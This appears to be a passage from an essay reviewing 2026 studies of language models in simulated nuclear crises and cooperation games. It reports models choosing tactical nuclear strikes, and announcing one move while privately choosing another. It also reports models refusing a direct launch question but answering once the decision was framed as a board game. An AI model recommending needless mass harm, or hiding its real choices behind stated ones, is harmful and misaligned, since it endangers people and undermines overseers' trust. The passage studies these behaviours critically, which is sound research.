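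Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

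In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent, so escalation served its goal of winning. These results bear on efficiency, but every game had a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to seek the kind of settlement Fearon described. Real leaders, unlike the models, would also lose cities and people they cared about.

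*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier study of 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closer to testing benevolence. A model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a conflict. A launch would destroy the enemy and guarantee victory without retaliation, so holding back has no strategic benefit. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although a stable concern for the victims should not depend on the language.

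### Human text, helpfulness and pretending

The text that models learn from includes many discussions of these games, so a model may cooperate because that text presents cooperation as the right answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated 56 percent of the time when they kept the same partner but only 28.5 percent when the experimenters shuffled the partners. That drop makes sense if people cooperate partly in the hope that a partner will return the favour. Most of the models either cooperated more after the shuffle or stayed highly cooperative, and one, Qwen, cooperated in every round of both versions. Such a model does not seem to be calculating what it will gain by cooperating, so its high cooperation rate is not evidence that calculation leads to peace.

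Training that rewards helpful answers could also explain why an ordinary model shares its points so readily and why the developer matters so much in Affonso's results. If so, the cooperation comes from deliberate design, which Fox and Shulman thought necessary, and not from intelligence alone. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may reduce cooperation because they derive partly from programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, though this explanation is speculative.

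Defenders of the efficiency argument can fairly reply that these models are not optimizers with a fixed goal, so their failures are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but the same reasoning applies to their successes. The experiments do not support the hope that restraint will automatically increase with capability, though they cannot rule out that it might in a very different kind of AI.

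A model may also treat a game as only a game. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the most helpful teammates in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, yet it used tactical nuclear weapons more often than any other model in Payne's. It may have been playing a ruthless leader, as a person might in a war game.

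Small changes to a game can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemmas but only 8 percent of the time in Affonso's tests. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, changed how often each of the five models cooperated. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one model's cooperation fell from 99 to 25 percent when it could see 80 past rounds instead of one, while several other models always cooperated. Gaining or losing points in these games did not affect any goal that a model had outside them.
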